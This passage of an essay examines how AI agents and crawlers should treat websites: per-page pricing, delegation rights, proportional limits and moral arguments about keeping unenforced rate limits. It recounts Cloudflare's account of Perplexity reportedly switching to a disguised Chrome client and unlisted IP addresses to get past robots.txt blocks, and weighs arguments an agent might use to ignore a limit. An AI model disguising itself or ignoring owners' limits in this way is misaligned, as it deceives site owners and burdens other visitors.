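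The details about Google come from Mohanadasan (2026), *I Made My Website Charge AI Agents A Penny Per Page*. Charging per fetch is easier to check than the alternatives because the site handles each request itself. This is slightly less true of pay-per-crawl, because when Cloudflare delivers a stored copy, the request never reaches the site's own server. The owner's record of that request then comes from Cloudflare, which also calculates the payment.

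### A tenth of a cent

The minimum price in pay-per-crawl is $0.001 a page. Rijo calculates that a million fetches at that price would bring in $1,000, before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. At the minimum price, a small site that crawlers fetched 10,000 pages from each month would earn at most $10 a month.

By comparison, OpenAI's contract with News Corp, the parent company of Dow Jones, is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, or more than $50 million a year. To earn $50 million a year at the minimum price, News Corp would have to sell 50 billion fetches annually, or about 1,600 every second. The comparison is inexact because a contract may also include archives and permission to display articles, but it suggests why a large publisher would rather negotiate than wait for crawlers to accept a price per page.

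Owners can charge more than the minimum, but they have little evidence of what crawlers would pay. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) tested pricing methods on articles from HardwareLuxx, a computer-hardware site that did not yet charge crawlers. The paper had no sales data, so it assumed that an article was worth more to AI companies if crawlers visited it more often, and scaled the values so that the median was two cents. That is a reasonable starting point for a simulation, but crawlers may visit a page often only because it is free.

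### Who has paid

Cloudflare has not named any crawler that pays through pay-per-crawl, which was still in closed beta in autumn 2026. The fullest account from a participating site comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. It already licensed its content to some AI companies and hoped that others, whose bots kept visiting, would pay per page.

In a podcast published by Stack Overflow (2026), its engineer Josh Zhang said that after the site replaced 403 refusals with 402 requests for payment, some bots stopped coming, "almost like they got the message." Janice Manningham, who works on product strategy at the company, hoped that the people behind the bots would provide payment details. Neither mentioned anyone who had done so, or any income.

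Stack Overflow was already refusing these bots before the change, so it lost no customers when they left. The site no longer had to refuse them, which gives some support to the idea that a price can reduce traffic. But Zhang didn't say how many bots or requests there were, and a bot that disappears under one name may return under another. In the same podcast, Zhang described scrapers that imitate human visitors so well that they fool advertisers.

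Allen, Kini and Whiteside report in *The next step for content creators in working with AI bots* that Cloudflare's customers were sending more than a billion 402 responses on an average day in 2025. They take this as a sign of strong interest in charging, but the figure counts requests for payment, and they give no figure for payments. A 402 can also just carry a message, such as an email address for licensing enquiries. Will Allen of Cloudflare told Stack Overflow that some operators respond by phoning the site to negotiate, a success that a count of page payments would miss.

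The figures for x402 look much better at first. Coinbase counted more than 169 million payments from 590,000 buyers to 100,000 sellers in the protocol's first year, according to InfoQ. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined 136.7 million payments, worth $44.1 million, made over the 280 days up to 23 June 2026 on Base, the blockchain that most x402 research has studied. They traced where the money came from and where it went afterwards.

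They found that 21% of the payments were fictitious. The payer and the recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated in a closed group of wallets. Another 64% moved between wallets that appeared to be linked, for example because the same unusual source had funded them. Some of these may have been a legitimate company's internal transfers, but they don't show that outside customers were buying anything. The remaining 15% went to recipients with no known link to the payer.

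Up to $20.3 million could have been genuine trade, but Ling and colleagues could trace only $187,861 to services they could name. The true total lies somewhere between those figures. Even the lower figure doesn't measure payments for web pages, because agents also use x402 to buy data and computing services.

Inflating the payment count costs very little because the facilitator, not the payer, covers the blockchain's fee for each transaction. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in fees. Their study ended eight days after AWS launched its product, so it provides almost no evidence on whether the large CDNs have since brought in real buyers.

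Charging agents for pages works technically. In September 2026, Mohanadasan set up a page that charged agents one cent, and Claude paid. But the largest known payments to publishers still come from contracts like News Corp's.

### Clients that go elsewhere

A client asked to pay for a page can look for a free one instead. One commenter quoted by InfoQ expects AI companies to do that, because "there is more than enough free (or synthetic) data out there". Another replied that programmers' documentation is harder to replace than ordinary articles. Each view is plausible for some sites. An agent looking for a hotel in Lisbon can choose among dozens of guides, but an agent trying to fix an unusual programming error may find the solution only on Stack Overflow.

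Losing these clients may be a failure for a site that wants income or readers, but not for one that mainly wants less traffic. AI systems that don't pay may stop citing the site, a risk summed up in the title of Manic's *Charging AI Bots Decides Which Agents Can Still Cite You* (2026). Stack Overflow avoids part of this risk by charging training bots while letting search engines in for free. That doesn't work for crawlers such as Googlebot, which collect pages for both training and search. Such mixed-use crawlers make more than 36% of the requests on Cloudflare's network from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare can identify.

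Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear reply for Cloudflare in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that free alternatives become scarcer as more sites refuse unpaid crawling. They argue that this scarcity has given publishers leverage, and point to more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. The argument makes sense, but the agreements are weak evidence for it, because Cloudflare introduced its default block only in July 2025 and OpenAI had signed with News Corp the year before.

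A scraper can also stay on the same site and pretend to be a person. InfoQ quotes another commenter, from the technology forum Hacker News, who asked why a bot would pay when it could use the public pages that people read for free. Sites can only respond by detecting disguised bots, which Zhang compares to a game of "whack-a-mole". Wherever detection fails, only crawlers that identify themselves honestly pay, so the price gives operators a new reason to lie.

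### Sites too small to negotiate

News Corp can negotiate with OpenAI, but the owner of a small hotel guide would probably not get a reply. Allen and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a bot copies three years of a regional news site's archives in minutes. Supporters of pay-per-crawl say the owner doesn't need to negotiate, because the owner sets a price and any registered crawler can accept it. Lohe and colleagues hope that the smallest seller can reach the same buyers on the same terms as the largest company.

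But a site owner who sets a price may not get it. Semafor's *Cloudflare puts prices on AI scraping* (2026) describes a two-sided market in which owners set minimum prices and crawlers set maximum bids. If one AI company's crawler never offers more than a tenth of a cent, a small site can accept that or forgo the sale, while a large publisher might persuade the company to raise its offer.

Evidence from x402 suggests that publishing a price doesn't bring many customers by itself. Ling and colleagues examined Coinbase's public catalogue, where sellers list services for agents to find. The 25,163 listings on Base had only 811 different payment recipients between them. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and only 249 had earned $10 or more in total. Many listings were near-duplicates from two automated sources, so the poor results partly reflect poor offerings. The results still offer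 little support for the hope that small sellers will do as well as large ones.

Charging through a CDN also makes sites dependent on the company that runs it. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, describes Cloudflare's marketplace as a new phase of "data enclosure", in which companies turn openly accessible material into something they can control and sell. A small site may earn income this way but have no say in how much the intermediary keeps. Small crawler operators may be unable to pay or to gain a site's trust.

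Small publishers could gain more influence by negotiating together, because an AI company can do without one hotel guide more easily than it can do without thousands of sites whose owners all ask for the same terms. The RSL Collective, a non-profit linked to the licence format, aims to negotiate for publishers as a group, roughly as music-rights societies collect fees for songwriters.

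## The view that an agent has the rights of the person who sent it

Pattison and colleagues argue that someone who may read a page or use an account should ordinarily be free to do so through an AI agent. In their view, a site that blocks the agent is blocking the person who sent it. Site owners who block, cap or charge an agent usually treat it instead as a visitor with no claim to the page.

Pattison and colleagues don't defend every automated client. They say most earlier bots did things that no user could do alone, and often served companies out for a quick profit. An agent can be confined to tasks that its user could do and is allowed to do. They also think ordinary people have a lot to gain, because agents could give them the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy, such as negotiating terms or challenging an unfair charge.

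### Using someone else's authority

The main principle of this view is delegation, under which a site needs a good reason to block an authenticated agent. The agent needs no right of its own because it uses the user's.

Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a medical surrogate, who decides with the patient's authority when the patient cannot, so a hospital that ignored the surrogate would be ignoring the patient. The comparison explains how authority can pass from one party to another. It is less useful for judging how much a refusal hurts, because the patient has no other way to decide, while most people can still open a page themselves if the site turns away their agent.

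They also compare the agent to a browser. They argue that an agent is just another tool for reaching the page, and that a site shouldn't admit people who use one browser and refuse people who use another. The comparison fits browsing agents well because, as Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* explains, an AI browser acts as its user and works through the same links, buttons and forms, so the site doesn't have to provide anything special.

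This view fits user-triggered fetchers less well. Chen and colleagues point out that a fetcher hands the page to software instead of showing it to the user, which arguably brings it under robots.txt. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also reuse pages fetched for one user to answer other people's questions, which no browser does. This makes each fetch look less like one person's own visit.

It also weakens Pattison and colleagues' answer to the objection that a newspaper may forbid subscribers to lend their accounts to agents, just as it may forbid lending them to friends. They argue that a friend might otherwise have bought a subscription, whereas an agent gains nothing for itself and would never have been a customer. That is true of the agent, but the company running it may gain if a page fetched for one user helps it serve another. Chen's group tested pages that anyone could open, so their results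 are not evidence that copies of paywalled pages reach other users.

Under agency law, which governs acting for others, an agent owes loyalty, care and obedience to the person it represents. If TripBot, the invented travel agent, books a room and also collects reviews to train its developer's model, the collecting goes beyond what the user authorised, so the user's rights don't cover it.

### Openness on both sides

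The principle of transparency would require sites to disclose which agents they admit, which they block and why. When a site secretly slows an agent, the agent's user is left thinking that the agent works badly. Users who knew the reason could switch agents or sites.

Agents would have to identify themselves and the people who authorised them. Otherwise, a site could not tell an agent with a subscriber's password from a scraper with a stolen one. For pages that people can read anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would require an agent to show only that someone authorised it, without naming that person.

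This requires more than Web Bot Auth, which doesn't show that any user sent the agent. Pattison and colleagues suggest building on existing login standards such as OAuth, which lets people give an app limited access to an account and withdraw it later.

### When a site may refuse

The principle of proportional restriction allows sites to limit agents in response to concrete risks. The evidence can come from incidents and audits, or from safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. Pattison and colleagues then apply a three-part test that courts use to judge whether a restriction on people's rights is proportionate:

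1. **Suitability.** The restriction must actually help to achieve its aim.
2. **Necessity.** No less restrictive measure would achieve the same aim.
3. **Balance.** The costs of the restriction must not outweigh its benefits.

Suppose agents overload the hotel guide's server every evening, and the owner bans them altogether. The ban is suitable because it reduces the load. It is unnecessary if a cap on agents' evening requests would also keep the site running. If no cap would work, the owner still has to compare the harm to people who rely on agents with the benefit to everyone else, which might justify an evening ban but not a permanent one.

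Pattison and colleagues accept server load and infrastructure costs as grounds for restricting agents. They also accept restrictions that prevent fraud, keep agents from buying controlled substances, protect other people's privacy, or stop conduct that would be illegal if the user did it. In exceptional cases, they would let a space such as a support group exclude agents because it exists for people to talk to each other.

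Their example of a justified exclusion is Wikipedia's ban on TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that began editing and creating articles in March 2026. The ban came after volunteers noticed the agent and it identified itself as an AI. One such agent does little harm, but hundreds could take up more time than the volunteers have. Human attention is the scarce resource, as it is for arXiv's moderators.

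They reject restrictions meant to trap users' data on a platform, protect the platform from competition or guard against purely speculative dangers. A platform might cite security when it really wants people to use its own agent, and the necessity test is supposed to expose such pretexts.

They are less certain about advertising. They write that protecting ad revenue "may also turn out to be" illegitimate, because the law lets people use ad blockers and an agent has much the same effect. Protecting ad revenue is also the basis for Cloudflare's new default, which blocks agents only on pages with advertisements.

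The law lets people install an ad blocker but doesn't oblige sites to serve those who do, so the comparison with ad blockers doesn't show that sites must serve agents. Pattison and colleagues concede that publishers could lose advertising income before other sources replace it, and say their principles allow restrictions based on cost in that case. A small publisher whose advertising pays for its server could therefore have a better case for restricting agents than a large platform protecting its profits.

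### What the companies promise

Several AI companies apply a version of this view to robots.txt. OpenAI, for example, states that ChatGPT-User visits pages because users have asked for something, so "robots.txt rules may not apply". Its training and search crawlers still follow the file. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*, OpenAI used to tell site owners that robots.txt covered all three, but later removed ChatGPT-User from that statement.

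Google writes that its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules" for the same reason. These fetchers include Google-Agent, which uses websites on people's behalf, a tool that reads pages aloud, and Feedfetcher, which Google describes as crawling news feeds for Google News. Crawling feeds for a news service is very different from opening one page for one person, so whether a fetcher follows robots.txt can depend largely on what its operator decides to call user-triggered.

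Perplexity, an AI search company, also says its Perplexity-User fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

Anthropic makes no such exception for Claude-User. It promises that its training crawler, its search crawler and Claude-User all respect robots.txt, and that it won't try to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out. A site owner who disallows Claude-User stops Claude from retrieving the site's pages to answer a user's question. These promises cover those three bots, and Anthropic has separate documentation for the hosted browsers Claude uses to complete tasks for people.

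The same question from the same person can therefore have different results depending on the assistant. If the hotel guide's robots.txt disallows both companies' fetchers, Claude-User should not fetch its pages, while ChatGPT-User may. Pattison and colleagues' principles don't clearly favour either policy. A person's browser doesn't consult robots.txt, which supports OpenAI's policy. But the file may contain a restriction that the owner has good reason to impose, and a fetcher that never reads the file can't take that restriction into account.

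### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The argument became public in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its requests. Some Cloudflare customers had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both its declared bots, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. They complained that Perplexity could still read their pages.

Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe a test by Cloudflare in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared bots. When Cloudflare's staff asked Perplexity about the sites, the answers included details of their content.

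According to Corral and colleagues, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared client, Perplexity switched to one that looked like Chrome on a Mac. Its requests came from a changing set of IP addresses outside Perplexity's published list. Cloudflare attributed 3 to 6 million requests a day to this disguised client across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared one. ChatGPT-User, tested the same way, stopped after reading robots.txt and also when it met a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of Verified bots and began blocking the disguised client.

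Perplexity denied the accusation. ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'* reports that a spokesperson called the research a "sales pitch" and said the bot in question "isn't even ours". TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* quotes a later, fuller explanation. Perplexity claimed that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers, for Perplexity's own. It said it sent fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase, for specialised tasks.

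Perplexity also objected to the word "crawling", saying it fetched a page because a user had just asked about it. According to Goodwin, in *AI search fight*, the company compared these fetches to those of a browser or an email client and said that rules for traditional crawlers shouldn't apply to them.

If Perplexity's figure of 45,000 requests is right, Cloudflare overstated the disguised traffic at least 60-fold. But the figure doesn't explain how Perplexity could describe brand-new sites that had blocked its declared bots. The 45,000 requests could easily include those made to answer a few test questions.

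Cloudflare's test could not show that Perplexity was crawling in bulk, because Cloudflare's own staff had asked about the sites it tested. Cloudflare also reported that requests from Perplexity-User rose and fell with the time of day in July 2025, as one would expect if people's questions triggered them, but that pattern covers only Perplexity's declared fetcher. Both companies had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cloudflare sells bot blocking and Perplexity needs pages to answer questions.

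Under Pattison and colleagues' principles, Perplexity had a reasonable argument for fetching a page that its user could have opened in a browser. It would have had no excuse for posing as Chrome, because the right to send an agent comes with a duty to identify it. But on the test sites, Cloudflare blocked the bots that Perplexity had declared. Operators have a reason to disguise their agents as long as doing so gets them past such blocks, so the duty to identify agents is unlikely to work unless sites also accept limits on blocking them.

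### The limit that delegation removes

Pattison and colleagues say an agent shouldn't count as a separate visitor as long as it is "subject to limits that the user would also be constrained by". But on most websites, the main limit on users was their own slowness, and people use agents in large part to escape it.

If "limits" means only a site's stated rules, all 3,000 agents in the earlier example can obey every rule on the hotel guide and still overload it. If "limits" also includes browsing no faster than a person, each agent has to wait about 30 seconds between pages. This would inconvenience users less than it seems, because they could do something else while they wait. But they couldn't get quick answers, and comparing hundreds of hotels would take hours.

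The comparisons with browsers and surrogates are little help here because neither multiplies what a person takes from a shared resource. Someone who changes browsers keeps reading at about the same speed, and a surrogate makes decisions for one patient.

Pattison and colleagues acknowledge that agents can be expensive to serve, and say platforms have told them that an agent answering a single question may cause 20 times as much traffic as a human user. They name no platform and describe no measurement, so the number is only a rough indication, but at that rate even a small share of visitors using agents can overload a server. Suppose 150 of the hotel guide's 3,000 visitors, or one in twenty, send agents, and each agent requests pages at 20 times a person's average rate. The agents request 100 pages a second and the other 2,850 visitors request 95, but the server can deliver only 100.

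They reply that training crawlers still cause most of the load and that their principles would not protect those crawlers from bans. That is a fair description of Cloudflare's network in 2025. But if user-triggered fetching grew at least 15-fold again, as it did that year, and training crawls stayed constant, the ratio of training crawls to user-triggered fetches would fall from 32 to about two. The count probably also misses many agents that use ordinary browsers. And a site that had banned every training crawler would still have to decide how to treat the remaining agents.

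Proportional restriction suits an aggregate constraint because it relies on evidence about a class of agents. Pattison and colleagues don't require an owner to prove that any single agent did damage.

Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, also think a user should be able to have an agent do what the user could do by hand, but they would withdraw that protection from an agent that ignores rate limits. They argue on economic grounds that developers have less reason to invest in agents that work well on a particular platform if it can shut out any agent at will, since it could later block theirs or demand a share of the proceeds. But if users can send any agent they like, developers have too little reason to restrain it, because much of the harm from excessive load falls on the platform and its other users.

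Zhang and Xu therefore propose certification. Platforms would have to admit any agent that meets standards for rate limits, security, privacy and auditing, and could refuse the rest. Zhang and Xu support this with a mathematical model and simulations that use illustrative values, so the results help explain the incentives but don't measure them. Pattison and colleagues would make the site justify each restriction, whereas under certification the agent has to qualify first. Certification is safer for an overloaded server, but harder for a student who has written an agent at home. Like other limits that apply to each client separately, it also doesn't guarantee that total traffic stays at a safe level.

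### Which limits would be fair

Applied to the hotel guide, Pattison and colleagues' principles would give roughly these results:

| The owner's rule | The owner's reason | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may open two pages a minute in the evening | The server is overloaded then | Fair if a looser cap would not be enough |
| No agents at any time | The server is overloaded in the evening | Unfair if a cap would work |
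| No agents that hide what they are | They look the same as scrapers | Fair |
| No agents except the guide's own | "Security" | Unfair without evidence that other agents are riskier |
| No agents on pages with advertisements | Agents don't look at advertisements | Probably unfair, but open to argument |
| Agents get slower service without being told | The server is overloaded | The cap may be fair, but the secrecy is not |

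A charge for each page could pass the same test. Pattison and colleagues welcome small payments by agents, and a price that reflects the cost of serving agents would be easy to justify. A price so high that people give up on outside agents and use the platform's own would in effect be a ban.

The owner can do the same with a rate limit, and users would find it hard to tell. A limit of two pages a minute may be all the server can spare, or it may be an excuse to keep agents out. Users would have to know how much traffic the server can handle, and Polli and colleagues advise owners not to reveal that in detail.

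## The view that agents should keep limits nobody enforces

A site's owner can ask every agent to slow down even when the owner cannot force any of them to. An agent may be able to carry on just by changing its address or imitating a browser. Some people think it should keep to the limit anyway. They can appeal to the combined harm of many requests, fairness to visitors who wait, and respect for the law.

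Suppose a library catalogue can answer 1,000 requests a minute, and its owner asks automated clients to wait when it is busy. In one minute, 5,000 copies of the same AI agent each need a page from it for a different person. If one copy doesn't wait, nobody notices, but if none of them wait, the catalogue receives five times the traffic it can handle.

### Harm that nobody does alone

The philosopher Derek Parfit described this pattern in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his "harmless torturers" example, which McMahan (2021) restates, each of a thousand people has a button that gives each of a thousand victims a shock too weak to feel. If they all press, every victim suffers badly, yet each torturer can say that no victim would have felt better without his shock. If each torturer had given all thousand shocks to one victim, nobody would doubt that he had acted wrongly. A crawler that sends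 5,000 requests is like a torturer who gives all his shocks to one victim, while 5,000 agents that send one request each are like the harmless torturers.

Parfit suggested that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms no one by itself. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, asks what puts an act in that set if the harm would be the same without it. On websites, Parfit's principle also leaves open who should hold back, because people using ordinary browsers send requests during the busy minute too, and their visits belong to the set as much as the agents' do. The owner's stated limit at least provides an answer, because the owner has asked automated clients to wait and lets people through.

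In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) tries to condemn such acts purely by the difference each one makes. In his main example, a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases change nothing, but every 25th leads to another order. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. The expected harm (the chance multiplied by the size of the harm) is therefore one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for every customer.

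The same calculation works for the catalogue. Suppose it crashes if it receives more than 1,000 requests in a minute, and a crash makes its readers wait a total of 50,000 minutes. If we leave out other visitors, a copy with no information about how many requests the other copies will send might treat every number from 0 to 4,999 as equally likely. Its own request causes the crash only if exactly 1,000 others arrive, which has a 1 in 5,000 chance. The expected harm is 50,000 ÷ 5,000, or ten minutes of other people's time. If ignoring the limit saves the user less than ten minutes, it does more expected harm than good.

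A message from the owner can change this figure. If the copy learns that between 950 and 1,049 other requests are on their way, its chance of causing the crash rises to 1 in 100 and the expected harm to 500 minutes. So an owner who can't enforce a limit can still give agents a reason to keep it by telling them something they couldn't observe themselves. A notice that a client has used up its own allowance is less informative, because the server may still have spare capacity.

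An agent can also lose its reason to keep a limit if it learns that exceeding the limit will make no difference. Kagan imagines a customer who gets a phone call from the "New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption" proving that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens that day. The 67th purchase changes nothing, so Kagan accepts that the customer may go ahead. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Nefsky has a related doubt about expected harm. She draws on Budolfson's argument that buffers in a supply chain can leave a buyer confident of being far from any threshold. An agent that visits a large server when traffic is low can be similarly confident that its requests won't overload it.

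Some harms seem to have no threshold. Suppose each request slows everyone's pages by a thousandth of a second. Nobody can feel that, but 5,000 requests add five seconds. Kagan argues that even cases like this must have a threshold. Suppose a torture victim feels no pain when all the switches on a device are off, and is in agony when all of them are on. If no single switch changed how he felt, he would still report no pain after the last one was turned on. So at least one switch must have made a difference he could feel.

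Nefsky objected in the same journal that year that Kagan's argument resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet a single grain is not a heap. The paradox shows that something is wrong with the reasoning, but not that one particular grain made the difference. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, thinks Nefsky found serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument but didn't show that his conclusion is false.

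This dispute matters less for servers than for pain. Software often has exact cut-offs, such as a queue with room for 500 requests or a browser that times out after 30 seconds, so a single extra request can push it past the limit. A delay of a thousandth of a second is also a measurable loss of time even if nobody notices it, whereas Kagan himself finds it hard to make sense of a pain that nobody feels.

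### Copies that decide alike

Kagan's argument is weakest for copies that can predict each other's behaviour. If a copy can predict that the other 4,999 will send a request, it knows that the catalogue will crash whether or not it sends its own. Its request then adds no expected harm, like the purchase after the phone call. All 5,000 copies can reason this way and send their requests, which crashes the catalogue.

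One response is to divide the harm equally among the copies, so that each copy's share would be ten minutes, whatever it knew about the others. Kagan rejects this because a share of the total has no particular connection with what one act changed. In a counterexample he borrows from Parfit, five people together save 25 lives when four could have done it, and equal division credits each of them with five lives. That credit would seem to justify joining the group instead of rescuing someone else who will otherwise die.

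Another response is to judge the policy that all the copies follow. The company that develops the agent writes one instruction about what to do at a busy site, and that instruction leads to 5,000 requests or to none. Kagan's examples include thousands of factory owners who each add a little pollution and have nobody in charge of them all. Here the developer is in charge of all the copies, so it can't excuse the crash by pointing out that each request was harmless.

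It is harder to say how a copy should reason in a situation its developer didn't foresee. Under causal decision theory, an agent should compare only the effects of its own possible acts. A copy can't cause the others to do anything, so it should treat the number of others that send as fixed. Critics of that theory reply that the copies run the same model on almost the same input, so each should expect most of the others to decide as it does. This matters even if the match is imperfect, because the catalogue crashes if slightly more than a fifth of the copies send.

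Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, partly supports judging policies. It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 people sending the same message, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". If they ask which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas when mixed, most are probably curious or careful, so Claude should answer. But some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

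That exercise is about misuse, where a few of the 1,000 people may have bad intentions. At the catalogue, everyone's intentions are harmless, and the damage comes from their combined requests. Claude would have to imagine all 1,000 requests arriving at once, a case Anthropic doesn't discuss.

Anthropic comes closer when it warns that Claude operates at scale, so its errors can be duplicated across conversations and become harder to correct. It also wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that an illegitimate seizure of power would need, and to refuse to help even though one refusal may change nothing. However, Anthropic also lists the counterfactual impact of Claude's own actions among the factors it should weigh, and for a single copy this could favour sending the request.

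Having all 5,000 copies stay away would be a bad policy, because people would go without their pages even though the catalogue could serve every copy in five minutes. A better policy is for each copy to pick one of the next six minutes at random. About 833 requests would then arrive each minute, and it would be extremely unlikely for any minute to get more than 1,000. The copies wouldn't have to communicate, but they would need to know roughly how many they are and how much the catalogue can handle. The owner usually knows more about both than any one copy does, which is another reason to take a stated waiting time seriously.

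### What visitors owe each other

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that when people restrict their freedom under common rules, those who benefit from this restraint owe the same in return. John Rawls developed the idea into a duty of fair play, which applies only if the arrangement is just and the person has accepted its benefits. Someone who rides the subway without paying relies on other passengers' fares to keep the trains running, even if one more fare would make no difference. Similarly, an agent that ignores a request to wait may get its page quickly only because other agents are waiting.

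Robert Nozick objected in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people can't put others under an obligation simply by giving them benefits. In his example, neighbours set up a public address system and take turns to entertain everyone for a day. One neighbour has sometimes enjoyed listening but never agreed to take part, and Nozick denies that this neighbour must give up a day when his turn comes.

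This objection is less convincing for a website, because an agent goes there deliberately to get something. It still has some force, because the agent's operator asked for a page but never agreed to the waiting rules, which the owner set alone. Rawls's condition that the arrangement be just also means that fair play doesn't oblige anyone to follow a rule that exists to shut out competitors.

An agent's operator owes this debt of fair play mainly to other operators whose programs wait. Hart wrote about people who restrict themselves, and a person who reads slowly isn't giving anything up. If no other operator's programs wait, there is no restraint to return. Garrett Cullity, whose version of the argument Nefsky examines, accepts that nobody takes unfair advantage until others have begun to do their part.

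Jonathan Glover thought the argument failed for voting, because one person staying at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. He contrasted this with pushing a car uphill, where the others have to push harder if one person doesn't help. An overloaded site can resemble the car. If the catalogue answers the first 1,000 requests and refuses the rest, an agent that jumps the queue takes a place from another visitor.

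If the catalogue crashes instead, and 4,999 requests would crash it as surely as 5,000, a single copy's waiting may be useless. Nefsky imagines a similar case, in which a man with the muscles of a two-year-old is asked to help push the car. His effort would neither speed up the car nor make the others' work easier, so she doubts that pushing could count as his fair share.

Nefsky thinks an act can help bring about a result even when the result would have been the same without it, so she doesn't conclude that people may do as they like. But in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023), she argues that appeals to fairness or participation can't replace an explanation of how the act could help. Without one, an agent could show solidarity by adding an apology to its request, which wouldn't help the server.

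### Obeying the law when nobody is watching

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users order them. They are most concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They want agents to be loyal to the people they serve, but only within the law, and they fear an "AI henchman" that will break any law its user wants broken.

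This proposal fits unenforced limits well when the limit is a law. Fear of prison or a fine deters people, but an AI agent has no such fear unless its developer builds in an equivalent. O'Keefe and his co-authors want agents to be designed to comply whether or not anyone would catch them breaking the law.

But most limits websites publish are not laws. A robots.txt file is voluntary, and Keller and Thomson leave open whether a recipient should follow a stated preference. Contracts and statutes give some limits legal force, but it is often unclear which ones. An agent that followed only the law could treat a limit sent by a failing server as optional. It might also treat a doubtful legal claim in a site's terms as binding, because its developer wanted to be safe.

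Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate safety codes that protect other people. A building code is usually law, so the comparison doesn't directly cover a line in a text file. But the reason to follow the code is that it protects others, and that reason can also apply to a traffic limit that no law requires. In such cases, the argument for keeping the limit again depends mainly on combined harm.

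### Reasons to ignore a limit

If every agent obeyed every stated limit, an owner could shut out a rival's agents by adding one line to a file. The principle of proportional restriction would rule out such a limit, but an agent can seldom tell it from a genuine one. If each agent judges for itself, it will tend to find a limit unreasonable whenever the limit gets in its way. Anthropic warns that Claude may talk itself into an unusual action through plausible-looking steps. It is usually safer to obey a doubtful limit for now and tell the user about it, as long as the delay does little harm.

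An agent's restraint can also benefit clients that ignore limits. Suppose nine in ten of the requests competing for the catalogue come from such clients. When a considerate agent gives up its place, one of them will probably take it. The considerate agent's user gets slower service and may switch to a pushier assistant. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that holding back is pointless if everyone else is certain to cause the harm anyway, and that the fault then lies with them.

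That argument is persuasive when the harm is certain, but often it isn't. If 1,200 requests are due in a minute and 200 of them wait, the catalogue stays up even if every other client ignores the limit. An agent that ignores the limit because it assumes others will can help cause the outage it expected.

Another objection is that an agent should put its user first, in keeping with the duty of loyalty that Pattison and colleagues take from agency law. But a human assistant can be loyal and still take a number at a busy counter. Loyalty forbids the assistant to trade away the client's interests for its own or its employer's benefit, but it doesn't entitle the client to be served first. The objection is stronger when a delay would seriously hurt the user, for example when the user needs a page's instructions for handling a medical emergency.

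Waiting and refusing also have downsides. Anthropic states that Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, because people may lose information or help they need. When many copies of an agent act alike, they multiply these losses just as they multiply traffic. If an owner mistakenly sets a wait of an hour instead of a minute, 5,000 copies that follow it delay their users by almost 5,000 hours in total. Users can do other things while they wait, which reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it.

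### Limits on load and wishes about use

The arguments from combined harm and fair play apply most directly to limits on server load, because an extra request uses capacity that other visitors need. They apply less directly to wishes about how a page is used afterwards, such as whether a company trains a model on it.

To tell whether a limit is meant to protect the server or to restrict how the text is used, an agent can ask whether the owner would still object if the agent got the same text elsewhere. An owner whose server was busy would have no reason to object, but an owner who doesn't want AI systems to summarise the text would object wherever the agent got it.

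It doesn't follow that agents may ignore wishes about use. If 5,000 agents summarise a recipe site, the site may lose the readers whose visits pay for new recipes, even though each summary costs it almost nothing. This is also a combined harm, but it is more open to dispute, because businesses often lose customers to better services and usually have no right to keep them. An agent would have to judge both whether the owner has a fair claim to those readers and whether its own visit contributes to the loss.

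The distinction also does not classify every rule. A site owner may write `Disallow: /search` to protect an expensive database or to keep competitors from studying a catalogue, and robots.txt has no field for the reason. The distinction shows which reasons to look for, but an agent may still have to guess which one the owner had.

### An hour's wait at a public archive

Suppose someone researching her family asks an agent to find her great-grandmother's baptism record, and the only official scan is in a public archive. The archive's server replies with a 429 status, a note that the service is busy, and a Retry-After header of 3,600 seconds. The server doesn't enforce the wait, so an immediate second request would probably succeed.

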